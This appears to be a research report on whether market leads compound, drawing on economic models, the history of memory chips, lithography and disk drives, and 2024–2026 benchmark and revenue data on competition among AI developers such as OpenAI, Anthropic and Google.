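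Athey and Schmutzler show that when research has uncertain results, the leader is more likely to extend its lead, but a lagging firm sometimes overtakes it and then has the stronger reason to invest. They also describe a 1999 paper by Cabral in which firms choose what kind of research to do as well as how much. A leader prefers projects similar to its rival's, so that they succeed or fail together and the gap stays open. A follower does better with a different approach, because it can't overtake the leader by copying it.

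A large base of loyal customers can make a leader compete less aggressively on price. In a model by Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer, which Athey and Schmutzler also discuss, customers stay with a firm after their first purchase because switching is costly. A firm with 100 such customers gives up $100 for every dollar it takes off its price, while a firm with 10 gives up $10. The smaller firm therefore charges less, wins more of the new customers and catches up. High switching costs may help a leader keep its existing customers, but in this model they also make it compete less for new ones.

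Athey and Schmutzler's result is less certain when firms are patient and can adjust their plans as the race unfolds, especially if there are more than two firms. Each firm must then consider how its investment today will affect what every rival does later, and some of those effects work against the leader.

### Learning from customers' data

The models so far treat experience as something that cuts costs or as a general benefit of adoption. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) study firms that use customer data to improve a product. They distinguish two kinds of learning that people often confuse when they talk about a data flywheel. With across-user learning, what a firm learns from some customers improves the product for all of them, as when data from drivers' phones improves Google Maps' traffic predictions. With within-user learning,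 what a firm learns about one customer improves the product only for that customer, as with a smart thermostat.

Across-user learning makes the whole product better with each period of sales, so in the basic version of the model a firm that wins one period wins all the later ones. Within-user learning gives existing customers a reason to stay that grows stronger the longer they stay, because a rival would have to learn their habits from scratch, but it doesn't attract new customers. Hagiu and Wright found that the same conditions decide which firm wins in both cases. The winner earns less with within-user learning, because each customer knows that a stronger rival would give them a better alternative later, so the winner has to charge less to keep them.

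In the model, a product's value to a customer is its value without data plus the value of what the firm has learned from data so far, which has a ceiling. Suppose an incumbent's product and a newcomer's are each worth 10 without data, and data can add at most 4. The incumbent has all the data it can use, so its product is worth 14. The newcomer could attract customers by selling below cost until it caught up. But then both products would be worth 14, and price competition would leave no profit to pay for the losses. So the newcomer doesn't try, and the incumbent keeps the market even though the newcomer could have caught up.

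Suppose instead that the newcomer's product is worth 12 without data, and that one period of sales would add 5. The newcomer starts behind the incumbent, 12 to 14, but would be ahead 17 to 14 a period later. It has to sell at a little more than 2 below cost for one period and can then earn about 3 per customer in every later period. The incumbent loses the market even though it had more data when the newcomer arrived. Customer data therefore protects a leader from rivals that could at best equal it, but protects it much less from a rival with a better product or a better way of using data.

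Hagiu and Wright also worked out when customers start to care what other customers choose. This happens when a product improves while people are still using it, as online services do. It also happens when a product combines both kinds of learning, because people who expect to stay with a product want to pick the one that others will improve. Expectations can then favour one firm and keep a better rival out. Without this effect, Hagiu and Wright found no systematic reason for the wrong firm to win. *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera based on their research, warns that treating all learning from data as a network effect leads to exaggerated claims of lock-in. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes Hagiu on the idea that customer data gives a firm an unbeatable cycle: "This thinking is usually wrong."

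### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

AI clearly has high fixed costs, which limit how many companies can survive. But every developer has to pay them again for each new generation of models, so they don't by themselves favour the leader.

AI developers also make their largest investments in advance, and Athey and Schmutzler's result is strongest for investments of this kind. Anthropic's long-term commitments for chips and servers, for example, limit its ability to respond when a rival does something unexpected. But a company that leads when it signs such contracts may no longer lead when the chips arrive. The result is also least certain when there are several serious competitors whose investors tolerate years of losses, as there are in AI. I would call this condition half met.

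The frontier doesn't yet have the fierce price competition between evenly matched firms that discourages newcomers and drives a leader to stay ahead. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times what it spent on compute to serve customers. In Hagiu and Wright's model the second-best firm sells nothing, yet OpenAI had large revenue while it trailed Anthropic. Customers evidently don't see the leading models as interchangeable, so a follower that catches up can still make money, which makes catching up worth the investment. The assumption of fierce price competition fits much better behind the frontier, where open models compete on price.

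Switching costs are low for a customer who sends text to a model and gets text back, since another model can do the same with modest changes. Vipra and Korinek point out that the specialised data used to adapt a model to one business, such as a hospital's treatment records, usually belongs to the customer. The hospital can take its records to a rival developer, so some within-user learning can move with the customer. The effect is less clear when an AI agent has worked inside a company for a year and the developer's software holds what the agent has learned about the company. The developer could then gain the protection Hagiu and Wright describe, though it might also compete less hard for new customers, as in Beggs and Klemperer's model.

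Imitation is quick but incomplete, with open models only a few months behind the best closed ones, so the research that assumes no early imitation doesn't apply directly. Vipra and Korinek thought that growing secrecy about how companies build their best models would make copying harder. They also pointed out that Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, but OpenAI was first to build a commercial success on it.

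A new generation of models only partly resets the race. When a developer trains a new model largely from scratch, its old model's quality doesn't reduce the computing bill, which helps followers. But the developer keeps its chips, its software, its staff's experience and the old model itself, which can write code and produce training data for the next one. Anthropic's newest models now bring in most of its revenue, so Vipra and Korinek's 2023 suspicion that much of the recent progress came from turning research into products rather than from better technology looks dated. When an advantage wears off this fast, market shares can even out although the leader invests more, according to Athey and Schmutzler.

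The biggest unknown is how much chatbots keep improving as they gather more user data. Chatbots can learn both across users and from each individual user, and developers can update them while people are using them, so they could meet all the conditions that Hagiu and Wright list for customers to follow one another. Whether these conditions matter depends on whether several developers already have enough users to have learned nearly all they can. If so, Hagiu and Wright's model predicts that the better product wins.

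## Changes of leader in semiconductors and other scale-driven industries

Several leading chip makers have lost their position, some after decades in front, while others have kept theirs through repeated changes of technology. The industry should suit a flywheel well, because factories cost billions, production experience lowers costs, and profits pay for the next plant. The best data on how much a leader gains by producing more than its rivals come from memory chips.

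### How much memory makers learn from their own output

Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM (dynamic random access memory) chips. When a factory starts making a new type of chip, as much as 90% of its output can be faulty, and with practice it can get this below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how fast costs fell and whose production experience lowered them. They used quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms that sold DRAM on the open market, covering seven generations of chips with capacities from about 4,000 bits (4K) to about 16 million (16M).

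They had no figures for each firm's costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. If each firm decides how much to make in light of what its rivals make, then

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

where 1.8 is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a chip sells for $10, a firm with 18% of the market has a cost of $9, and a firm with 3.6% has a cost of $9.80. This cost is net of the savings that a firm expects later from the practice it gets by making one more chip now.

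Irwin and Klenow found that a chipmaker's costs fell by about 20% on average each time its experience doubled. They counted a firm's experience as its own output plus a fraction of all other firms' output. They estimated that fraction at about 0.3, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. Foreign rivals' output helped as much as domestic rivals' output.

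That fraction strongly affects the leader's advantage. Suppose firms have made 60 million chips of one type, including 20 million by the leader and 10 million by a follower. The leader's experience is equivalent to making 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 32 million chips, and the follower's to making 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 million. The leader has made twice as many chips, but its costs are only about 8% lower. Its costs would be 20% lower if firms learned nothing from one another.

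Little of this experience carried over to the next chip. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of seven generations, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market with the 64K chip, while five others left.

The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady cost trend over time, the average stayed at 18%, but the estimate fell to 1.3% for the 1M chip and rose to 31.5% for the 4M chip. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, learning also takes deliberate work, and a company loses some of what it has learned when it moves a new process away from the site that developed it. A memory leader therefore had to regain most of its cost advantage with each new chip, and having the money to do this was very important.

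### Memory from American to Japanese to Korean firms

American companies that made chips for sale held the entire US DRAM market in 1975 but only 5% of it in 1986, according to the Cato Institute. Japanese firms took their place, and in 1981 they had 69.5% of world sales of the 64K chip, with Hitachi alone at 40%, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains how Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips. Twice, the Japanese firms had almost caught up with the current American chip when the Americans released the next one. In the late 1970s the Japanese firms developed the 16K and 64K chips at the same time and put most of their research into manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times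 as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

Developing two generations at once was expensive. From 1973 to 1978, American producers spent 12% of their sales on plant and equipment, while Japanese producers spent 17.8%. The Japanese producers belonged to electronics groups that could support the chip business with profits from other products, and they had easy access to bank loans. Most American producers sold only chips, so they cut investment when chip sales fell.

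Samsung then did much the same to the Japanese. It sold its first DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984, after a Korean state research institute had advised that only a country with more than 100 million people could support a semiconductor industry. The Samsung group provided most of the funding. From 1988 to 1991 the company invested 2.3 times as much in DRAM each year as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. It also bet early on 8-inch wafers, when most producers used 6-inch ones. The 8-inch equipment was 1.8 times as productive and normally cost 1.4 times as much, but Samsung bought during a slump and paid only 1.2 times as much. This made its equipment cost per unit of output a third lower than with 6-inch wafers.

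Japanese firms made it easier for Samsung to become the world leader in DRAM by 1992. They had decided that DRAM was becoming a low-margin commodity and moved money into custom chips. Toshiba and NEC also chose to build memory cells down into the silicon, a method they later had to abandon. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan helped Samsung too, by putting a floor under DRAM prices. This earned Japanese producers an estimated $3–4 billion but also kept the Korean newcomers in business. Much of Shin's evidence comes from Samsung's own data and interviews with its officials, so his explanation may give Samsung's management too much credit.

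Samsung avoided the earlier mistake of cutting back and invested ahead of the industry in several downturns. It was also the first to order 12-inch equipment in volume. From 1993 to 2000 it spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM as the average of the four main Japanese producers. Lin's *The memory industry (3)* describes how most of Taiwan's DRAM makers instead traded factory capacity for licensed technology, which left them open to control by their partners. The three largest producers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) had just over half of the world market in 2008 and now have more than 95%, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry.

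Samsung nevertheless lost the top position to one of the other two, SK Hynix. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside a processor so that data can move quickly between them. SK Hynix began making it in 2013, but for years few customers wanted it, until AI developers needed it in huge quantities. SK Hynix became Nvidia's main supplier, while Samsung struggled to get its versions through Nvidia's tests. In early 2025 market researchers put SK Hynix narrowly ahead in total DRAM revenue, the first time in more than thirty years that Samsung had not led. SK Hynix had earlier learned from Samsung. Shin writes that a senior Samsung engineer who moved to the company in 2001 brought Samsung's mass-production methods with him, and that they were crucial to its recovery.

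Losing the lead didn't ruin Samsung. Counterpoint Research cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the company's operating profit in 2028 will exceed that of Japan's 100 most profitable listed companies combined. A company in second place can be extremely profitable when a market has three suppliers and a shortage.

### Intel and TSMC

Shin wrote in 2015 that Intel had led in microprocessors, the chips that run computers, for more than four decades. But Intel was already close to losing its lead in manufacturing. Intel designed its chips and made them in its own factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company founded in 1987 with large state backing, makes chips that other companies design. Intel introduced a new three-dimensional transistor in 2011, and TSMC began making a comparable one in volume about four years later.

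Intel planned its next process, which it called 10-nanometre, for about 2016. It tried to pack in far more transistors in one step, using older lithography equipment, and too many of the chips were faulty. Volume production slipped to 2019. TSMC improved in smaller steps and reached a similar density in 2018.

Phones gave TSMC the customers to pay for those steps. Intel turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone. Paul Otellini, its chief executive at the time, later said that Intel had overestimated the cost and that sales were a hundred times what anyone had expected. By the mid-2010s, people were buying more than a billion smartphones a year and fewer than 300 million personal computers. Apple began using TSMC for its main iPhone chip in 2014 and ordered large numbers of chips on new processes almost every year. Those orders helped pay for the factories and gave TSMC's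 engineers practice at a scale that Intel's own products no longer matched.

Intel kept earning large profits that it could reinvest, but it spent them on a manufacturing process that didn't work and on chips for a market that had stopped growing.

### Lithography and hard disks

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers by shining light through a mask. For *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people and collected data on every product the industry developed between 1962 and 1986. The basic technology barely changed, but manufacturers rearranged the parts four times, and a different company led after each redesign. In the earliest machines the mask touched the wafer. Proximity machines left a small gap, scanners projected the image with mirrors, and steppers exposed the wafer one small area at a time. The table gives shares of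 sales within each type of machine up to 1986, when the newest type had just come onto the market.

| Type of machine | New leader | A previous leader |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Most of the old leaders had invested heavily in the new machines. Henderson and Clark argue that they failed because their engineers looked for problems where the old machine had had them. Kasper, which sold about half of all contact machines in 1973, added a gap to its existing design. The part that set the gap had mattered little before, but now the whole image depended on it. When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors elsewhere in their production. Its engineers examined Canon's machine, judged it by the standards for contact machines and decided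 it was a copy of their own. GCA later said that Nikon's stepper was a copy of its own machine.

This is a problem for Athey and Schmutzler's argument that the firm ahead will pull away because it invests more, since a leader can invest more and get less for it. The same thing happened when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) show that in 1959 Western Electric and eight makers of vacuum tubes received 78% of the US government's research funding for the semiconductor industry but had only 37% of sales.

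Henderson and Clark chose lithography partly because it offered several examples of leaders losing their position when the product was redesigned, so their study can't show how often this happens elsewhere. The history of hard disks suggests that lithography isn't unique. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found that of the 17 companies making disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's operation had failed or been sold by 1995. Of the 129 firms that entered during those years, 109 also failed.

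The established firms in Christensen's study usually led in improvements their customers had asked for, such as better recording heads. They fell behind when disk drives became smaller. Makers of 14-inch drives sold to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted far more storage than the first 8-inch drives could hold. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never sold an 8-inch drive. New firms sold the smaller drives to minicomputer makers instead. These drives then improved faster than mainframe users' needs grew, and eventually took the mainframe market as well.

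Seagate, the leader in 5.25-inch disk drives, had 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985 but shelved them because its main customers, makers of desktop computers, wanted more capacity. Conner Peripherals, a new firm, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. Seagate entered the 3.5-inch market in 1988, survived, and bought Conner in 1996. Its size and cash gave it a second chance that smaller firms didn't get.

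### Leads that have lasted

ASML, a Dutch company founded in 1984, overtook Nikon in lithography in the early 2000s. It has kept its lead through the kind of redesign in which earlier leaders lost theirs. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Air absorbs this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and very smooth mirrors direct it. The technology took about two decades to develop. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped pay for the research. Nikon and Canon didn't bring a rival machine to market, and ASML is still the only supplier.

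Adner and Kapoor studied nine generations of lithography from 1962 to 2005 and offer an explanation for why being first is a bigger advantage in some generations than in others. If the hardest problems are in parts that go into the machine, such as lenses, rivals struggle to follow the first company to solve them. If customers are waiting for something else, such as a better light-sensitive coating, the leader can't sell many machines yet and its rivals have time to catch up. In extreme ultraviolet lithography, the light source and mirrors were so hard to make that ASML faced no competition despite delays in other parts of the technology.

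TSMC has led in the most advanced chip manufacturing since about 2018, and makes most of the chips that AI developers use. It sells to almost every chip designer and competes with none of them. When demand moved from computers to phones and then to AI, the winning designers were already its customers or could easily become customers. ASML is in a similar position because it sells machines to every large chipmaker. Intel's factories depended on Intel's own products, so shifts in demand to new kinds of customers threatened them.

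In 2007 Nvidia, which designs chips that TSMC makes, released CUDA, free software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other calculations. When neural networks took off after 2012, researchers were already writing for these chips, and the code they shared made the chips more useful to other researchers. A competitor with an equally fast chip would still have to persuade people to rewrite and retest their software. This is close to Arthur's model, in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to later buyers.

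Nvidia's weak point is that a few very large customers buy much of what it makes. They can afford to write their own software, and both Google and OpenAI have designed their own chips. Nvidia has also led in AI for less time than Samsung had led in memory when Shin wrote about how firmly Samsung held its lead.

### How far this carries over to AI

Shorter generations give AI leaders more chances to lose their lead. A memory generation lasted three or four years, while an AI model may lead for only a few months. If a leader has a 10% chance of losing its place at each new generation, its chance of leading throughout a decade is about 73% with three generations and about 12% with twenty. But most new models are closer to Kasper's yearly improvements than to Canon's redesign, so the chance of losing the lead at each one may be much smaller than 10%. The number of redesigns matters more than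 the number of models. The move from chatbots to agents that carry out long tasks was probably a redesign, because developers had to train models differently and sell them to different customers.

AI leads should be more durable than Irwin and Klenow's results suggest, because an AI developer can use its old model to help build the next one, while chipmakers could not use a 64K chip to help make a 256K chip.

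Patient capital matters in AI much as it did in semiconductors, and it mostly helps the companies that are behind. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising profits, much as Samsung's group supported its memory business. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the American chipmakers of the 1970s, since they have no other business to pay for research when sales fall. Investors have covered the shortfall so far, but AI has not yet had a slump like the ones in which Japanese and Korean chipmakers gained most of their ground. It is therefore unclear whether investors would keep funding these companies through a slump as a parent company would.

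Strategic errors may do less lasting harm in AI than in semiconductors. Intel needed years to recover from a bad process because each attempt involved new equipment and many months of production trials. An AI developer that chooses the wrong training method can start again within months, provided it still has chips. This helps followers as well as the leader recover from mistakes. An error about how much compute to order is much harder to correct, because developers sign compute contracts years ahead.

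The leading disk-drive makers that Christensen studied lost their position because they listened to their best customers, and an AI leader could lose its lead the same way. A developer that earns most of its money from programmers has good reason to build what programmers ask for, even if a cheaper and weaker model is finding new users elsewhere. General models reduce this danger, since one model can serve many kinds of customer. Selling model access to other companies for use in their products also helps, much as making chips for other companies helped TSMC. But TSMC's customers don't have to worry that it will compete with them, whereas AI developers do compete with some of the software companies that buy their models.

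The comparison between AI and advanced lithography is weakest on copying. A rival that buys one of ASML's machines still can't build one, because it lacks the suppliers and the years of practice. With access to a leading AI model, a rival can collect the model's answers and train on them, and anyone who obtained its parameters could run it at once. In this respect AI models look more like DRAM in the 1970s and 1980s, when rivals learned a good deal from the leader's work. Nvidia's software shows that code can protect a leader if many other people have built on it. AI developers may get some of that protection as companies build agents around a particular model, but the agents themselves could make it cheaper to rewrite that work for a rival's model.

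## How often the lead has changed hands among AI developers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other company matched GPT-4 for almost a year. OpenAI did not then pull further ahead, as it should have if leads compounded. It lost its lead in models, though less often than the usual counts suggest, and lost its lead in sales more decisively.

### Seventeen new leaders, nine changes of company

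The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, on a scale that puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model should get 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's index score. On a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, a model at 145 should get 48% and a model at 150 should get 72%.

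Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but in eight of those cases OpenAI overtook its own model. The table lists the other nine, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

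| Date | New leader | Model it passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | GPT-4 | 0.3 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | GPT-4o | 1.2 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | o1 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 |
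| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 |

Most of these gaps are smaller than the error in the scores. Epoch gives each model a range that should contain its true score nine times in ten, and the ranges of the old and new leader overlap in every case except o1-mini's, though Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5 Pro's barely do. The June 2026 change shows how little a gap of less than a point means. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In Epoch's study of how long leads last, which used slightly different data, GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 0.3 points. By September Fable 5 was ahead again.

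Up to September 2026, the lead clearly changed companies once, in OpenAI's favour, and there were eight near-ties. OpenAI led on about 80% of the days between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, Anthropic on 16% and Google on 3%. No other company has led.

The pace seems to have picked up in the autumn. Globaïa, which makes science graphics, counted 12 changes of leading company in Epoch's data by the time the top score reached 174, which would mean three more since June. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, because Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Publications* named Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models.

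### What happened to the large leads

Large leads are better evidence than near-ties of whether leads compound, because a near-tie leaves hardly any lead to grow. OpenAI has opened two large leads since GPT-4. Its o1 model, released in December 2024, was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, cut the gap to 3 points with its R1 model. Anthropic cut it to 0.9 in February, and Google took the lead in March.

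The second lead at first looked like the product of a flywheel. OpenAI was 1.2 points ahead of its nearest rival in early February 2026, 3.6 points ahead in March and 5.8 in late April. Loop gain estimated from those three releases would have been well above 1. Anthropic drew level seven weeks after the third release. Both leads equaled five or six months of progress at the pace Epoch measured, 14 points a year since September 2024, and both ended with the rivals' next round of releases.

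OpenAI has been good at regaining the lead, which may reflect a lasting advantage in money, staff or methods, but that is different from a lead that reinforces itself.

The index also averages over skills that customers value very differently. As recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Fable 5 solved 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The gap was proportionally wider on paid freelance projects such as design, video editing and data analysis. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, against 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5, at 8.3%, despite scoring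 slightly lower on Epoch's index.

By September 2026 it had become hard to name a leader. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices, while OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere. Neither company had tested its new model against the other's.

### Anthropic passes OpenAI in sales

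Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its total for 2025, according to PYMNTS (2026). That puts its 2025 total below $5.6 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly three times as large as Anthropic's, which puts it below about $17 billion.

Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026 come from results it published when it sold shares. This report calculates its first two quarters from the third-quarter revenue and growth rates that the Russian technology site iXBT gives in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish its results, so its figures are from The Information, as reported by Asianet Newsable.

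| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 0.8 |
| Second quarter | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.7 |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $22.4 billion | 1.5 |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales between April and June, although OpenAI had the higher score on Epoch's index for most of that quarter. Anthropic therefore didn't need the best general model to take the lead in sales. It had a strong position with businesses, which iXBT attributes to its programming tools.

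Coding agents suit a company that charges by use. A person chatting with an AI model can use it only as fast as they can read its answers. An agent can work on a program for hours, generating text that nobody reads in full, and the customer pays for all of it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers were recently doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. Few customers will be that keen, but the finding shows how much one worker can consume.

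OpenAI had far more users, but most of its early ones were consumers, who, as Dan Niles pointed out, are used to getting internet services such as search for free. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 for each of its billion or so users, even including what businesses paid. It began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $1 billion a year, which was small next to what Anthropic was adding each quarter. OpenAI's revenue, too, now comes mostly from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman.

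Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, including the cut those companies keep. This exaggerates its lead over OpenAI, but Anthropic would probably still be ahead without counting that cut. The cut would have to equal 41% of Anthropic's total third-quarter sales, including direct sales, to bring its revenue down to OpenAI's. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies, they would have to keep more than 80 cents of every dollar they sold.

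The other warning concerns two conflicting figures for OpenAI's run rate. OpenAI told investors in September that it was about $50 billion, according to iXBT, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of the month. The quarterly total fits the lower figure. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $2.9 billion each for July and August. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September and only $2.1 billion in each of the earlier months, less than OpenAI's monthly average in the spring. The higher figure may include other items, such as signed contracts or the cloud companies' share of sales. For revenue on OpenAI's usual basis, $50 billion is the better number.

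The last column of the table, which matters most for the flywheel, shows Anthropic's revenue rising from 0.8 to 1.7 times OpenAI's and then staying at 1.7. In the third quarter OpenAI grew about 49% and Anthropic 47%, so Anthropic's relative lead stopped growing one quarter after it appeared. The gap in dollars still widened, from $4.8 billion to $7 billion, which gave Anthropic more extra money to spend than before. OpenAI had cut prices, released new models and expanded its agent business while making an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so outside money paid for part of its recovery.

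### How long customers stay

Anthropic disclosed that models less than six months old bring in more than 80% of its revenue, but that share mostly reflects new customers and increased spending, rather than customers dropping older models for better ones. If the figure describes the third quarter, revenue six months earlier was about 28% of the new level. Even if every customer from that time had kept the same model and spent the same amount, with all the growth going to newer models, those newer models would have made up 72% of revenue. The actual share implies that older models brought in at most $3.4 billion, down from as much as $4.7 billion, so some customers did move off them.

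It also doesn't show whether these customers would switch to another company. Moving from one Claude model to the next is easy because the bill, the contract and the software around the model stay the same, so a company could upgrade often without ever leaving Anthropic.

There is less evidence on customers moving between AI developers. The software developers on Vercel send most of their text to open models but most of their money to Anthropic, and they seem to be moving the simpler work and leaving the expensive work where it is. Among consumers, downloads of Claude in India, the largest market for both Anthropic and OpenAI, rose more than fifteenfold in a year while ChatGPT's fell 21%, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Downloads are a poor measure of revenue, though, and Claude started from a low base.

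Prices suggest that developers aren't confident their customers will stay. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, two months after OpenAI's much larger cut. The Chinese developer Moonshot was selling its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. Falling costs would also lower prices, so the cuts don't prove that loyalty is weak. But they make it harder for any leader to fund its next model by charging loyal customers more.

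### Users, cash and late starts

If starting advantages compounded, the companies with the most users or money in 2022 should be furthest ahead now. The table compares six developers on Epoch's index up to 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Position at the start | Days in first place | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most chatbot users | 1,020 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | Small, founded by former OpenAI staff | 208 | 0 |
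| Google | Cash, users and its own chips | 39 | 5.4 |
| xAI | Founded in 2023 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Cash and users | 0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese, little known before 2025 | 0 | 7.3 |

Google needed fourteen months to match GPT-4 and has held first place for less than six weeks in total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that Google controls more AI computing power than anyone else, so a chip shortage doesn't explain its record. Google may still sell a slightly weaker model to more people through its own phones and software.

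Meta's results were more erratic. Its largest Llama 3.1 model came within a point of the leader in July 2024. Nine months later the best version of Llama 4 was 11.6 points behind, and by September 2026 Meta had closed only part of that gap. Steady advertising profits allowed Meta to keep competing, but they didn't prevent a bad generation of models.

Newcomers can get close to the lead quickly, but staying there is hard. In July 2025, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI came within 0.6 points of the leader, OpenAI. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5 and was 3 points ahead, and xAI has not been as close since. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5.

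Epoch AI found that every model to reach first place since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, scored almost the same as GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5's release, and used about a seventh of the computing by Epoch's estimates.

Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, a lag of four months, according to Epoch AI. This is a large gap, about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It amounts to only a few months because closed models were improving unusually fast, gaining 8 points between October 2025 and March 2026.

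### The 2023 prediction, and why reversals don't settle it

Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck predicted that nobody could catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026. Applied to a single company, that prediction has failed, and Anthropic is the best evidence against it. Anthropic went 21 months without first place, from September 2024 to June 2026, and then caught the company that had been ahead for most of that time.

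Anthropic's claim, however, was about a group, and the record is more favourable to that claim. Since November 2025, no company other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has come within four points of first place. In the sixteen months before that, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had each come within about three points. The group may be pulling away, or a few rivals may have released a run of weak models. The prediction can't be fully tested yet, because it was about the generations that follow the 2026 models.

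Frequent reversals are also compatible with a strong loop among the leaders, because developers release models at different times. Suppose two developers each improve by 14 points a year and release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. Each new model then scores 2.3 points above the rival's latest, and first place changes hands six times a year although neither developer is gaining on the other. If one is really a point ahead, the stronger developer's releases score 3.3 points above the rival's latest model, and the rival's score 1.3 points above the stronger developer's. The lead keeps alternating until the true gap exceeds 2.3 points. With a loop gain of 1.08 per release, a 1-point gap takes eleven releases, or nearly four years, to grow that large. Leads could have been compounding at that rate ever since ChatGPT appeared without making the top of the index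 look much different.

The two large leads that OpenAI lost count against this explanation. Both were well over 2.3 points, and a loop gain above 1 should have widened them. Keeping the flywheel explanation requires assuming that Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each had an unusually good model at the right moment. That could happen once, but it is less convincing as an explanation for two lost leads in fifteen months.

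The flywheels may entrench a leading group of developers rather than a single leader. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a developer outside the group would have to get that money from investors or another business. Both companies could keep reinvesting enough to stay ahead of everyone else, while chance and timing decided which of them was first. But a developer's place in the group isn't secure. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored higher than any model Google had released by the end of August.

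## Whether revenue or investors pay for frontier compute

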